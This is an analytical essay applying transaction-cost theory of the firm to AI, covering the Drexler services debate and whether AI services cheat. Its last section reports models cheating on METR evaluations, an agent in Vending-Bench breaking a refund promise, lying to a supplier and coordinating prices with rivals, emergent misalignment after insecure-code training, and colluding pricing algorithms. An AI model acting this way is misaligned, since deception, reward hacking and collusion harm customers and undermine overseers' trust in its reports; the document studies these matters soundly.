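| Specialised tools and equipment | 5 | Positive in all, significant in 3 |
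| Specialised skills and know-how | 7 | Positive and significant in 6, negative and significant in 1 |
| Capacity that depends on one buyer | 3 | Positive in all, significant in 2 |
| Location beside the other party | 3 | Mixed, with one significant result, which is positive |
| Need for delivery at an exact time | 4 | Positive in all, significant in 3 |
| Complexity | 8 | Positive and significant in 6, mixed in 1, U-shaped in 1 |
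| Uncertainty | 4 | Positive and significant on some measure in 3, not significant in 1 |

Lafontaine and Slade called the weight of this evidence "overwhelming", and the results agree closely across industries as different as shipbuilding, clothing and trucking. But the rows are less independent than they look. Three studies by Masten, alone or with colleagues, account for three of the five results on tools and two of the three on location. Monteverde and Teece's engineering rating appears under both know-how and complexity because parts that take a lot of engineering are usually complicated, and their data can't separate the two effects.

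The review also raised the possibility that the results agreed too well, because journals may prefer to publish papers that confirm a theory. It noted that few studies besides Masten's aerospace paper tested specificity and complexity in combination.

The measures are often subjective. Researchers commonly asked managers how specialised a part was, and a manager whose company has made a part for twenty years may consider it more unusual than an outsider would. A supposed cause of ownership can also change at the same time as ownership. When an oil company takes a petrol station back from an independent dealer, for example, it often converts the station from full service to self-service. If a study finds a link between company ownership and self-service, it is therefore hard to tell which decision led to the other.

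### When other theories fit better

The results for retailing are less favourable to Williamson. Many chains run some outlets themselves and license others to franchisees, independent owners who pay to use the brand. Lafontaine and Slade list nine studies of how this choice depends on the local operator's effort, and every significant result shows less company ownership where that effort matters more. A franchisee who spends years building up a restaurant's local trade has made an investment that is worth much less elsewhere. Williamson's theory would predict that the chain owns such a restaurant. Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership predicts the opposite, because the franchisee will invest more if he owns the business.

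A British study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar split among manufacturers. Companies were more likely to own their suppliers when the buyer's industry did a lot of research and development, and less likely when the supplier's industry did. This fits the tool example in the previous section, where the side whose investment matters more should own the tool. It is harder to explain with a theory in which every increase in specificity is a reason to merge. For ordinary purchases of parts, though, Lafontaine and Slade found little support for Grossman and Hart's theory where the two theories make different predictions.

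Pierre Azoulay found that drug companies hire outside firms for clinical trials that mainly produce data but run trials in-house when they also produce new knowledge. An outside firm paid for each completed patient record has a strong reason to complete records and little reason to notice anything interesting. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't, paying for the measurable part draws effort away from the other, and a salaried employee may do the whole job better. This gives firms a reason to do work in-house even when it requires no relationship-specific investment and the supplier doesn't cheat.

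Companies also merge for market power. A manufacturer may buy a supplier to make its competitors pay more for parts. Lafontaine and Slade found that half of the studies showed no sign of this, even though researchers had looked mainly in concentrated industries, where they expected to find it. Overall, Lafontaine and Slade concluded that most vertical mergers were good for consumers as well as for the companies. That makes efficiency a reasonable first guess for why two companies merged, but it doesn't show that the efficiency came from avoiding hold-up.

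### Suppliers that hardly supply their owners

All of these studies assume that companies own suppliers to get their products. Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson tested this in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), using US census records of what factories ship and where. They looked at plants whose owner also had a plant in an industry that buys their product. They counted a shipment as internal if it went to a postal area where the owner had one of these buying plants. About half of the supplying plants shipped nothing to their own company.

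The typical plant still shipped little of its output within its own company when the method changed. Among plants that did not export, 49.7% made no internal shipments, the median plant shipped less than 0.1% of its output internally, and only 1.6% shipped everything internally. Counting a shipment to any plant of the company as internal raised the median share to 4.9%. Using counties instead of the smaller postal areas to identify internal shipments raised it to 7.2%, although this probably counts many sales to unrelated neighbours. A minority of plants do supply their owners heavily, and the top tenth of non-exporting plants shipped at least 46.5% of their output internally.

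If the furniture maker owned a sawmill like the typical plant in these data, the mill would sell almost all its planks to other companies. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson suggested that the owner gains by sharing intangible inputs, such as good management or knowledge of how to run a plant. They found that after a company buys a plant, the plant begins to resemble the buyer's other plants in several respects, as one would expect if the buyer brought its own methods. But nobody observed the management being transferred, and other explanations are possible. For example, a company might keep a sawmill mainly as insurance against a timber shortage, and in most years the shipments would look the same.

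The census finding doesn't contradict Monteverde and Teece or Masten. They started with the parts a company needed and asked whether it made them, while Atalay and his colleagues started with the suppliers a company owned and asked where their products went. GM can make its most specialised components itself to avoid hold-up even if most supplier plants in the economy are owned for some other reason. The finding is strong evidence against assuming that hold-up explains vertical ownership in general, but much weaker evidence against Williamson's explanation of why firms make particular parts themselves.

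### What carries over to AI

The best-supported prediction is that companies keep work in-house when it is both specialised and hard to describe in a contract. Part of the reason is the difficulty of writing the contract, which doesn't depend on human character. The furniture maker in the tax example couldn't list in advance every column its tax services would need, whether accountants or programs did the work. Complexity and uncertainty should therefore still make separate AI services harder to buy.

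Know-how is different, and it accounts for some of the strongest results. Carmakers took engineering work in-house because a supplier's engineers carried their knowledge in their heads. An AI service stores what it learns about a customer's habits in files, as notes, records of past jobs or adjusted weights. The customer is much less locked in if the contract provides a copy that works with another supplier's system, but is locked in much as GM was if the supplier keeps the files. The field studies can't be used to predict which terms will become usual, since they cover workers whose knowledge nobody could copy.

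The findings on franchising depend even more on human motivation. Franchisees work harder because they keep the profit, and nothing suggests that a language model works harder for a share of the takings. But the model's developer and the company that sells the service do respond to profit, so the results on ownership may still apply to them even if they don't apply to the software. Similarly, a model can't threaten to resign as the Fisher brothers could, but its owner can withdraw it or raise the price.

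The finding about shared management is harder to apply to AI. If companies own plants mainly to spread their know-how, software that anyone can copy might let one company spread it much further, or might let that company sell the know-how to others without buying their plants. The census data don't show which is more likely.

Trucking offers a small precedent for how information technology affects whether firms do work themselves or hire it out. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied on-board computers that American trucking companies installed between 1987 and 1997. Features that let a company check how its drivers drove encouraged shippers to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers find the nearest truck for each load encouraged shippers to hire outside carriers.

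## Arguments that carry the theory over to AI systems

### Programs that pay one another

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed letting the parts of a computer system trade with one another. On most computers a central program, the operating system, decides how much memory and processor time each running program gets. Under their proposal, memory and processor time would have owners who charged for them. A program would pay for what it used and pass the cost on to whoever it was working for, perhaps adding a royalty for its author. They thought that knowledge of which jobs matter most is scattered among thousands of programmers, where no central scheduler can collect it, and that prices would let each program use what its own programmer knew.

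If trade works that well, every small routine could be a separate trader, which raises Coase's question of why firms exist. They answered as Coase did, that each sale between programs has overheads, such as advertising, negotiating, keeping accounts and establishing enough trust, and that many of these stay the same however small the job is. They therefore predicted that small programs would group into "firms" that trade with outsiders but divide income internally by low-overhead rules.

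As an invented example, suppose that keeping accounts for a job takes 1 unit of computing and saves 2% of the computing the job uses, because the program can track where its resources went. Negotiating a price takes another 30 units and saves a further 3%. A 20-unit job is too small for either, since accounts would save only 0.4 units. At 400 units, accounts save 8 units, but negotiating would take 30 units to save 12. At 5,000 units, negotiating saves 150 units and is worthwhile. If fifty of the 20-unit jobs were combined, one set of accounts would take 1 unit and save 20. Miller and Drexler expected competition to determine the job size at which each practice becomes worthwhile.

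They had no direct evidence for this prediction. They cited experiments in which people, and in one case simple programs, traded in auctions and reached prices close to those recommended in economic theory. Those results suggest that simple programs can trade, but they are little evidence about whether programs would form firms. Today's software does look roughly as they predicted, though programmers would probably have built it that way without reading any economics. Functions inside one program call each other without anyone keeping accounts, while a call to another company's model is usually billed.

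### Why specialised services might win

Drexler's 2019 report still describes a system of many bounded parts, but its economic case rests more on the division of labour than on prices. Customers want many different jobs done, and those jobs require different abilities. A system that needs some chemistry can call a chemistry service, which should cost less than learning chemistry. In the tax example, an agent doesn't need to learn the depreciation tables if it can call a calculator that contains them. Building a missing specialist costs money once, and later jobs can reuse it.

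How much a single agent saves depends on how closely the jobs are connected. In the discussion that followed the report, Drexler argued that fields such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning have few direct links, so a system divided along those lines loses little. He thought this was due to the tasks themselves. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suspected that the links seem few because human minds can't hold enough at once to see them. He admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this, and neither of them had measurements.

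Drexler argued that a unified agent, with one system and one goal, seems simpler to many people only because they draw it as a single box. An agent that can do chemistry, planning and law still needs something inside the box to move information between those abilities and decide which to use. He added that any mechanism that works inside the box could also connect separate services. For example, services could exchange long lists of numbers instead of written text, and developers could jointly train services that often work together.

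This is a good reply to the claim that integration costs nothing, but it doesn't show that the machinery costs the same on both sides of a boundary. Coase's explanation of firms depends on those costs being different. Drexler's suggestions for connecting services also weaken the boundaries between them. If two services have trained together and exchange numbers that no person can read, engineers will find it harder to test or replace either one separately, and the safety case for services depends on their ability to do so. Shah raised the same worry about opacity.

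### What the critics said

Shah based his main objection on the recent success of end-to-end training, in which an algorithm adjusts a whole system at once according to its final result, and engineers don't specify what one stage should pass to the next. He said that in computer vision and language processing this method had outperformed systems that engineers had divided by hand, and that it seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because divided systems need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

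The tax example shows why this might happen. If the document reader and the calculator were trained together on finished returns, each wrong deduction would lead to updates in the reader as well as the calculator. The reader might learn to pass on the date the saw entered service without anyone having to specify that field. This would save the work of writing the specification, which is a transaction cost in the ordinary sense.

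But Shah's examples are mostly tasks with one clear result, such as labelling a picture, and a system that labels pictures is a bounded service however developers trained it. Drexler argued in the report that general ability consists of many tasks, each with its own beginning and end, so developers have no single result on which to train the whole. Shah's evidence therefore supports larger services better than it supports one agent for everything.

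Two years later Shah stated his view more carefully. He wrote that for any task there is some level of data, model size and computing power above which the end-to-end system performs better on cases like those in its training. Below that level, which is higher for harder tasks, the divided system usually performs better. He had also accepted that divided systems cope better with unfamiliar cases. As data, model size and computing power grow, end-to-end systems take over one task after another, while people use divided systems for new and harder ones. On this view, experiments comparing one agent with several can go out of date quickly.

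Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, while the less powerful the services are, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave several reasons why combining them would be hard. One is that some work doesn't divide well. While writing his criticism, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and the impression changed as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Merging services that need the same faculties would also be cheaper than keeping them separate, which economists would call an economy of scope.

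Ngo's most serious objection to Drexler concerns how services are combined. Choosing the right services for an unfamiliar task and fitting them together takes a broad understanding of the world. A system that could do this for any task would already be close to the general agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, but it is unclear whether a divided coordinator could compete with a single one.

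Ngo objected to requiring that people understand every part of a capable system and everything that passes between the parts, because he doubted that people understand thinking well enough to divide it up efficiently. He didn't claim that such a system would have no parts. He also expected companies to remove people from the process to save time, since waiting for a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice only causes delay.

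Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, was more sympathetic to Drexler but still undecided. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he noted that modularity, or building from parts that people can work on separately, usually makes software easier to develop. He thought it mattered less for machine learning, although real products mix learned components with ordinary code. He proposed counting the independently trained modules in a self-driving car. More than ten would support Drexler's view of modularity, and fewer would count against it. McCluskey looked for the answer but didn't find a clear one. This count is a fairer test than most of the arguments in the debate, though the number ten is arbitrary. It would also measure only integration in weights, not in ownership, since one carmaker could own all the modules.

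McCluskey also considered how much delay human checking would cause. Drexler wanted people to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower goals that they could check. McCluskey guessed that this would delay a cure by somewhere between hours and months, compared with an agent working alone, and he expected most people to accept the delay. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but the cancer example came close enough to worry him. He was about 50% confident that Drexler's approach, with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

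One disadvantage of making services easy to combine for good purposes is that it also becomes easier to assemble an agent from them. Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, asked why somebody couldn't create a general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both access to the internet. McCluskey expected the owners of powerful planning services to limit them to senior decision-makers, and he doubted that a random collection of the remaining services would be dangerous. He may be right, but his argument relies on the owners' restrictions.

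### Hanson's reply

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) noted that Drexler and his critics agreed that people can watch and control the interfaces between services more easily than their insides, but disagreed about how much work would end up inside each service. He called a set of tasks a "lump" if splitting it up would be much less efficient. He argued that how much work ends up inside each service is the make-or-buy question from economics, and that smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless tight coordination or the difficulty of contracting favours a large one.

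Hanson compared the fear of one giant AI agent with the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end in a few enormous firms. He wrote that most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thought the critics treated the history of business and software as irrelevant, and so repeated an old beginner's mistake of underestimating how hard it is to run huge firms or build large programs without internal structure. He added that machine learning systems had more structure than people recognized.

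He concluded that if large AI providers are dangerous, governments should reduce the other things that make technology firms large. He listed incentives to form patent pools (in which companies share their patents), the fixed costs of complying with regulation, taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them, and the lack of common carriers in new network industries (firms that, like railways, must serve every customer on similar terms). For example, if the furniture maker can buy tax research for 200 or do it in-house for 206, it buys. A 5% tax on the purchase raises the price to 210, so the company does the same work in-house instead.

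Hanson's complaint about the critics is only partly fair. Ngo's argument about shared faculties is one of the reasons economists give for large firms, though Ngo didn't use their term. But the critics mostly didn't explain what would stop the lump from growing. Hanson relied on a record of human firms, whose limited size is usually explained by overstretched managers and weakened incentives. It is unclear whether these have any equivalent in a program, so the record is much weaker evidence about AI agents than about companies.

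His proposals also address only ownership. Thousands of small firms could each sell the same powerful general agent, built on rented weights. Spreading ownership this way would help if the danger is a few companies with too much market power, but would do little if the danger is an agent that pursues the wrong goals.

### Matching the terms

Participants in the 2019 debate mostly argued about the theory's conclusions without saying what its terms refer to in an AI system. The table below is an attempt to specify this.

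| Term in the theory | Closest counterpart in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | A request to another system, the information sent with it, and the answer | Well between separate systems, badly inside one network |
| Transaction cost | Writing the request, passing information, checking the answer, waiting | Well, and much of it is measurable in tokens and time |
| Bounded rationality | A limited context window, missing information, mistakes | Well |
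| Incomplete contract | A specification that omits something the job turns out to need | Well |
| Opportunism | A provider that exploits its customers, or a model that cheats | Clear for providers, disputed for models |
| Specific asset | Records, instructions and trained adjustments that suit one customer | Partly, because files are easy to copy |
| Hold-up | A provider raises its price after a customer has built its systems around the service | Well, but the parties are companies |
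| Manager's order | An instruction from a coordinating program | Partly, because the program doesn't negotiate over wages |
| Incentives | Profit for the owner, nothing comparable for the software | Badly |
| Limit on firm size | A crowded context, harder testing, tasks that interfere in training | Unsettled |

When a furniture maker buys an answer from a tax research service, "transaction" is the easiest of the theory's terms to apply to AI systems. One program sends a question, another returns an answer, and the furniture maker pays. When a single agent reads the invoice and then works out the deduction, there is no order, delivery or price. The agent still has to carry information from one step to the next, and can fail to do so, but any count of transactions inside a neural network depends on where the researcher divides one from the next.

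AI also changes who bears the costs. In Coase's account, the company that chooses between making and buying bears the cost of its choice. With AI, the customer pays for tokens and waits for results, the developer pays for training and for the engineers who write specifications, and if an agent does damage, some of the harm falls on people who never bought anything. Suppose separate services cost the customer 3 more per job than a unified agent but reduce the expected harm to outsiders by 5. Separate services are better overall, but the customer will still choose the agent unless the law makes someone in the deal pay for the harm. The theory can predict what companies will choose, but their choice may not be the safest design, or even the cheapest once everyone's costs are counted.

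The limit on firm size is the hardest part of the theory to apply to AI systems, because of Williamson's puzzle of selective intervention. A unified agent that calls a specialised service whenever the service would do better, and otherwise does the work itself, should never do worse than the services alone. Williamson's answer for companies is that nobody can enforce the promises behind such an arrangement, but that doesn't apply to an agent that calls a calculator.

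More ordinary problems might limit the agent. It may misjudge when a service would do better, its context fills up as the job goes on, it may use a large and expensive model for easy steps, and its developers have to test a system that can attempt almost anything. But none of the writers in the debate showed that these problems grow with the range of an agent's work in the way Coase thought management costs grow with the size of a firm. An agent that calls services is also their customer, so its success wouldn't make them disappear.

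### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that a company can copy a trained model but not a human specialist. Miller and Drexler noted that a computer system can expand its specialised labour almost instantly and cut it back without human distress. If a supplier adds copies for one large customer and that customer leaves, the supplier can move the computers to other work, so building capacity for a single buyer is less risky than in Williamson's examples.

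Copying alone doesn't favour either design, because a company can copy both general and specialised models. The number of jobs matters more. If a specialised tax model costs 100,000 to train and saves 0.50 on each return compared with a general model, it pays for itself after 200,000 returns. A large tax business would train one, while a small business would use one only if it could buy access from the large business.

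AI models also earn no wages, so software has no direct counterpart to the higher pay that Coase thought large firms might need to offer, or to the weaker incentives of Williamson's salaried managers. Both still apply to the staff of the companies that develop and sell the software. The next section covers the separate question of whether models pursue their own goals to a customer's detriment.

The last difference makes separate services cheaper to use. Miller and Drexler observed that human law can only punish violations, while a computer system can make some of them impossible. In the kind of system they favoured, a program could gain access to another program only by creating it, by receiving access from its own creator, or by receiving access in a message from a program that already had it. A furniture maker could then keep its payroll data from the research service without a confidentiality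 clause or a lawsuit. Access limits don't guarantee good work, though, since a service with the right permissions can still misread the tax code.

### Drexler's second look

When Drexler reviewed his report four years later, he also accepted that large language models had weakened his claim about complexity by putting broad abilities into one system. He thought this undercut the argument significantly, though not decisively.

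He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent was worth more than an equally capable set of task-focused agents, and he thought a unified agent would be riskier and harder to develop. He attributed much of the interest in unified agents to inertia, bragging rights and the habit of picturing AI as a person. He also thought general models made specialisation easier, because developers could adapt one model to a narrow job with further training or instructions, often making it cheaper and more reliable at that job.

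Drexler also predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate other models, until they worked much like general agents. He expected these systems to be easier to monitor and correct than a unified agent because of how people would build them. Here he concedes a good deal to Ngo, who had said the coordinating service would be the difficult part. Drexler also now thought that somebody would probably build general agents even though services had reduced their value. In 2019 he had reassured readers that there was no compelling reason to build them, but that is much less reassuring if people will build them anyway.

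### Two papers from 2026

Two recent papers, neither peer reviewed, apply Coase's question directly to AI systems. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) considers a single AI system whose internal modules compete for computing resources, and asks why every parameter shouldn't be a separate competitor. Following Coase, it answers that competition itself uses computing resources, because the system has to collect demands, evaluate performance and update each module's share. With millions of competitors, this would take far more computing than the useful work. A module should therefore grow until coordinating one more part inside it takes as much computing as competing with that part outside.

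The proposed system has five modules, called Exploration, Reasoning, Knowledge, Rules and Adaptation. Chai compares their boundaries to property rights, because a system that tracks what each module uses and contributes can trace a failure to one of them. The design is also supposed to penalise bad behaviour. If the system makes up a plausible answer that conflicts with its stored facts, the responsible modules should lose some of their resources, so that making up answers leaves them worse off.

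The paper contains no experiment showing that this happens, and refers to companion manuscripts by the same author for the mechanisms. Chai measures neither of the costs that are supposed to set the boundary. The designer chose the number of modules, five, and Chai says the system can't learn how many to have. The rule could therefore justify almost any number of modules after the fact, a weakness critics also found in Coase's original argument. Chai also acknowledges that the competition could settle into bland, low-effort answers, and that people would always have to choose the values and watch the system.

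Guarraci's working paper *From the Boundary of the Firm to the Boundary of the Agent* (2026) treats a person, a team, a company or a program as an agent. It says two agents should merge when merging reduces errors and surprises by more than it increases the cost of coordination and supervision. It divides coordination costs into communication, computation, interpretation, delay, error, misalignment and monitoring, most of which a company could estimate from its own records.

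One result gives the best number of units for a job. Suppose 40 components must all stay consistent with one another, and the work of coordinating the components within a unit grows with the square of their number. With a single unit, the coordination work is 40 × 40 = 1,600. Dividing the components into m equal units reduces this to 1,600/m, but suppose each unit's interface adds 100.

| Units | Cost inside the units | Cost of interfaces | Total |
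|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 8 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 |

In general, if A is the cost of coordinating everything in one unit and B is the cost of an interface, the cheapest number of units is the square root of A/B, which is 4 here. Guarraci argues that software agents make interfaces cheaper and so favour dividing work among more units. If an interface cost 25 instead of 100, the best number would rise to 8. This formula assumes that each unit needs only a few connections. If every unit had to connect to every other, the paper's alternative formula would give 2 units in the original example, and cheaper interfaces would raise the number more slowly.

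Another result concerns the loss from a narrow interface between one side that makes a decision and another that holds information that would improve it. Under particular statistical assumptions, the loss falls to a quarter with each extra bit the interface can carry (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A loss of 64 with no communication becomes 16 with one bit and 4 with two. This result supports using separate services, but the proof assumes that the sender knows how its information bears on the decision and encodes it in the best possible way. The first assumption fails in the tax example, where the document reader's table had room for another date but nobody knew that the date would matter.

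Guarraci proves these results from stated assumptions and doesn't test whether the assumptions hold. He says the simulation is not calibrated to real organisations, and he proposes a study of how companies handle technical incidents before and after they introduce software agents, but reports no data from one. The claim that agents will favour finer division also holds only if interface costs fall faster than internal ones. If AI cut both to a quarter, A would be 400 and B would be 25, and the best number of units would still be 4. The effect of the telephone in Coase's example likewise depended on which cost fell more.

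## Whether AI services cheat, and what remains of the theory if they do not

Part of the cost of dividing work between companies comes from guarding against a partner who cheats. This cost should shrink if developers can build AI services that reliably don't cheat. Williamson thought that without opportunism there would be little left for his theory to explain.

### Why Williamson needed dishonesty

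As described earlier, Williamson argued that honest parties could cover every gap in a contract with one general promise to share information and cooperate. He therefore concluded in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993) that "but for opportunism, most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish." Honest parties could still pursue their own interests, so the owner of the only suitable mine could charge a monopoly price. But if the mine flooded, the owner and the customer would quickly agree on a sensible new arrangement instead of fighting over the old one.

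He also argued that the danger of dishonesty affects prices even when nobody cheats. Suppose a metalworking shop needs 100 to cover the cost of a job, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the customer will exploit a gap in the contract and cost the shop 60. In a competitive trade, the shop then has to charge 106. If the customer puts down a deposit that cuts the chance to one in thirty, the shop can charge 102, so the deposit is worthwhile if arranging it costs the customer less than 4. If both parties were certain to be honest, the price would be 100 and nobody would need a deposit.

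Many people dislike this picture of human nature. The management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued in 1996 that it was dangerous for managers to act on it, because doing so can make it true. If the furniture maker watches its joiner as though he were a thief, the joiner may stop making any effort that nobody measures, which the company will take as a reason to watch him more closely. They also argued that firms have advantages of their own and aren't just substitutes for failed markets.

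*The Secret Life of Mundane Transaction Costs* (Langlois 2005) describes part of Williamson's reply to Ghoshal and Moran. He said they had taken spending on locks and guard dogs as their central example, whereas his theory was about lawful, everyday decisions such as whether to make or buy a part. He may be right about the example, but this doesn't answer the charge that suspecting people of cheating leads them to cheat. The charge is weaker for software, because a program doesn't resent being audited.

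Another criticism matters more for AI. *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm* (Conner and Prahalad, 1996) assumes that nobody cheats and concludes that there would still be a reason to have firms, because people apply different knowledge to a job depending on whether they work inside one firm or under a contract between two. Suppose a furniture maker and an outside joiner honestly disagree about whether a chair needs a dowel or whether glue will hold it together. They have to argue until one of them is persuaded. If the joiner is an employee, he can fit the dowel without being convinced, so the company can use its knowledge without teaching it to him.

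Conner and Prahalad offered this as an addition to Williamson's theory, though they thought knowledge could sometimes outweigh opportunism. Twenty years later, Nicolai Foss and Libby Weber proposed that costly conflicts come from people framing a situation differently, without any bad faith. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, welcomed the proposal and remarked that scholars had credibly criticised Williamson's assumption of opportunism for decades without making much progress on an alternative.

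### Software that doesn't mind working

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, suggests that the limits on the size of human firms may be peculiar to humans. People can put only some of what they know into words, and they pass it on slowly, while programs can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, so somebody has to check on them. Developers can, at least in principle, design an AI agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk, and then neither a manager nor a contract has to guard against shirking.

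They describe two ways this could produce larger firms. As a company's agents work, they generate data that the company can use to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to every agent it runs. Agents could also lower the cost of keeping many different abilities in one company. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge to combine their abilities or split to separate them. As the cost of holding unrelated abilities falls, the economy in the model changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. The model shows such a jump is possible, but nobody knows whether real costs are near the point where it would happen.

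Wei Dai made a similar argument about firm size in 2019. He thought that companies can't grow indefinitely because the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people. He attributed most of this cost to people wanting different things. Most of it would therefore disappear if one person controlled a company run entirely by AI systems aligned with that person, meaning that they reliably tried to do what he or she wanted.

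His main example was private information. Suppose a company makes a part for 10 and could sell it to three others, which value it at 100, 60 and 40. The seller doesn't know which buyer is which, and if it asks, they will all name a low figure. Its best single price is 60, which brings a profit of 100 from two buyers, while a price of 100 or 40 would bring only 90. The third buyer goes without, although it values the part at 30 more than the cost of making it. If copies of one AI system ran all four companies for one owner, the buyers' copies could report their true values and the third buyer would get its part.

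Dai suggested that the merged companies could continue as separate divisions, with head office intervening only when coordination brought a gain. Williamson called this policy selective intervention and thought it fails because head office and its managers can't rely on each other's promises. Dai was in effect claiming that aligned AI systems could keep those promises.

Rohin Shah found the argument compelling if developers can build aligned systems at a human level of general ability, but he said that differences in information would remain. When he worked in large companies, he said, he struggled because the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, not because he disagreed with its aims, and explaining a whole plan to every part of an organisation takes effort even if every part wants it to succeed. He added that a division inside a giant company no longer competes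 with outside firms, so the company can't learn from watching which ones fail, though he guessed that this effect was small.

By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies more than anything else. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had told him that people who share values can still coordinate badly. Shah and Dai were reasoning from experience and theory, and had no measurements.

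Both of them thought that separate AI services would still have conflicts of interest, which Dai saw as another pressure towards a single agent. But if honest software makes it cheaper to manage work inside a firm, it also makes it cheaper to buy that work from outside. A company that can rely on a tax research service has less need to own one. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to reduce the cost of buying too, since they can research a market and check prices for a customer. In 1999 Williamson wrote that if nobody were opportunistic, the differences between firms, public agencies and markets would all disappear, which would leave no reason to prefer one giant firm.

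In the invented example from the section on Coase and Williamson, arranging a transaction cost 2 + 6k on the market and 11 + k inside a firm, where k was the degree of specificity. If honesty removed the parts that rise with k, the market would cost 2 and the firm 11. The firm would then be cheaper only if honesty also cut its starting cost, which partly reflects weak incentives and office politics, from 11 to below 2.

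The choice between one agent and many services depends on whom the AI systems are honest with. Dai's systems are loyal to one owner. They would be honest with that owner and each other, but would presumably help the owner deceive a customer. Such systems would remove conflict within companies but not between them, which favours large companies. Systems that were honest with everybody would remove both kinds of conflict, and their effect on the size of firms would be unclear. Developers could aim for either kind of system, and both can be called "aligned".

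### Services that cheat

Cheating by an AI service may come from the model itself, the company that owns it, or several copies of a model acting together, and what helps against one may not help against the others.

A model may cheat even if it doesn't dislike work. Developers train many models by rewarding outputs that pass a check, and if there is an easier way to pass than doing the job, training can reward that too. The drug companies Azoulay studied had the same trouble with outside firms that they paid per completed record. Hadfield and Koh accept that an AI agent's aims may differ from those its designers intended, and that it might cheat in ways people can't detect.

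In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't regard these figures as robust, but they differ more than twentyfold. METR's staff were looking for cheating, and a customer who checked only whether the same work passed a test could badly misjudge what the model can do.

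Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500, orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded the competing agents to charge the same prices, such as $2.50 for standard items.

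The instructions all but invited this behaviour, and no real customer lost any money. The total also doesn't show how much of the profit came from lying, since a model may simply be good at ordering stock. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a tax service from a cautious company would behave. It is better evidence that a capable model can cheat without detailed instructions, because nobody told the agent to lie about refunds or fix prices.

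Adapting a general model to one narrow job may also change how it behaves on other tasks. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues gave a language model further training on writing code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, it suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which the original model hadn't done. Drexler had hoped that developers would turn general models into services through further training on narrow tasks. Most such training doesn't involve insecure code, but a buyer can't assume that a specialised version is as honest as the model it came from.

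### Honest services with dishonest owners

The furniture maker's contract would be with the company that sells the service, not with the model, and that company is run by people who want to make money. It may raise its prices once the customer's records are in its system, as in the hold-up example, recommend products that earn it a commission, or switch to a cheaper model without telling the customer. It could do all of this while the service answered every question truthfully, so the honesty of the models would be no evidence about the conduct of the firms that rent them out.

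Owners can also use AI agents to bargain harder. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a person can gain by having someone with different incentives negotiate for them. The most useful delegate is usually less eager for a deal than the person they represent. Human lawyers who truly don't care whether the deal goes through are hard to find, but an owner can simply program an AI agent to be indifferent.

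Suppose a job costs a supplier 60 and is worth 100 to a customer. The supplier tells its agent to refuse anything below 85, and the customer tells its agent to pay no more than 75. Both agents follow their instructions and neither lies, but the job doesn't get done and the gain of 40 is lost. Hadfield and Koh warn that owners could end up competing to set tougher instructions. The conflict is between the two companies, and agents that follow instructions more reliably make it worse.

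### Copies that act together

A company that buys four services from four suppliers may expect them to compete and to check each other. It has less reason to expect this if all four rent the same model, and there is some evidence that programs can collude against their customers.

Hadfield and Koh summarise several studies of pricing software. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, and by Fish and colleagues in 2024 using language models, independent programs that repeatedly set prices against each other ended up charging more than the competitive price. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became available in 2017. They found that stations' margins rose after they adopted it, but only if they had local competitors. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both used the software. This pattern is easier to explain if the software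 weakened competition than if it only helped stations predict demand.

One explanation for such results involves no secret agreement. Programs like these learn by trying out prices and repeating whatever worked. If one cuts its price on a day when few people happen to be buying, it earns little and rarely tries another cut. If its competitors have also learned to avoid price cuts, prices stay high. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a version of this among simulated trading programs, and Abada and Lambin found that forcing programs to keep experimenting pushed prices back towards the competitive level. The programs aren't opportunistic in Williamson's sense, because they use no guile, but customers still overpay.

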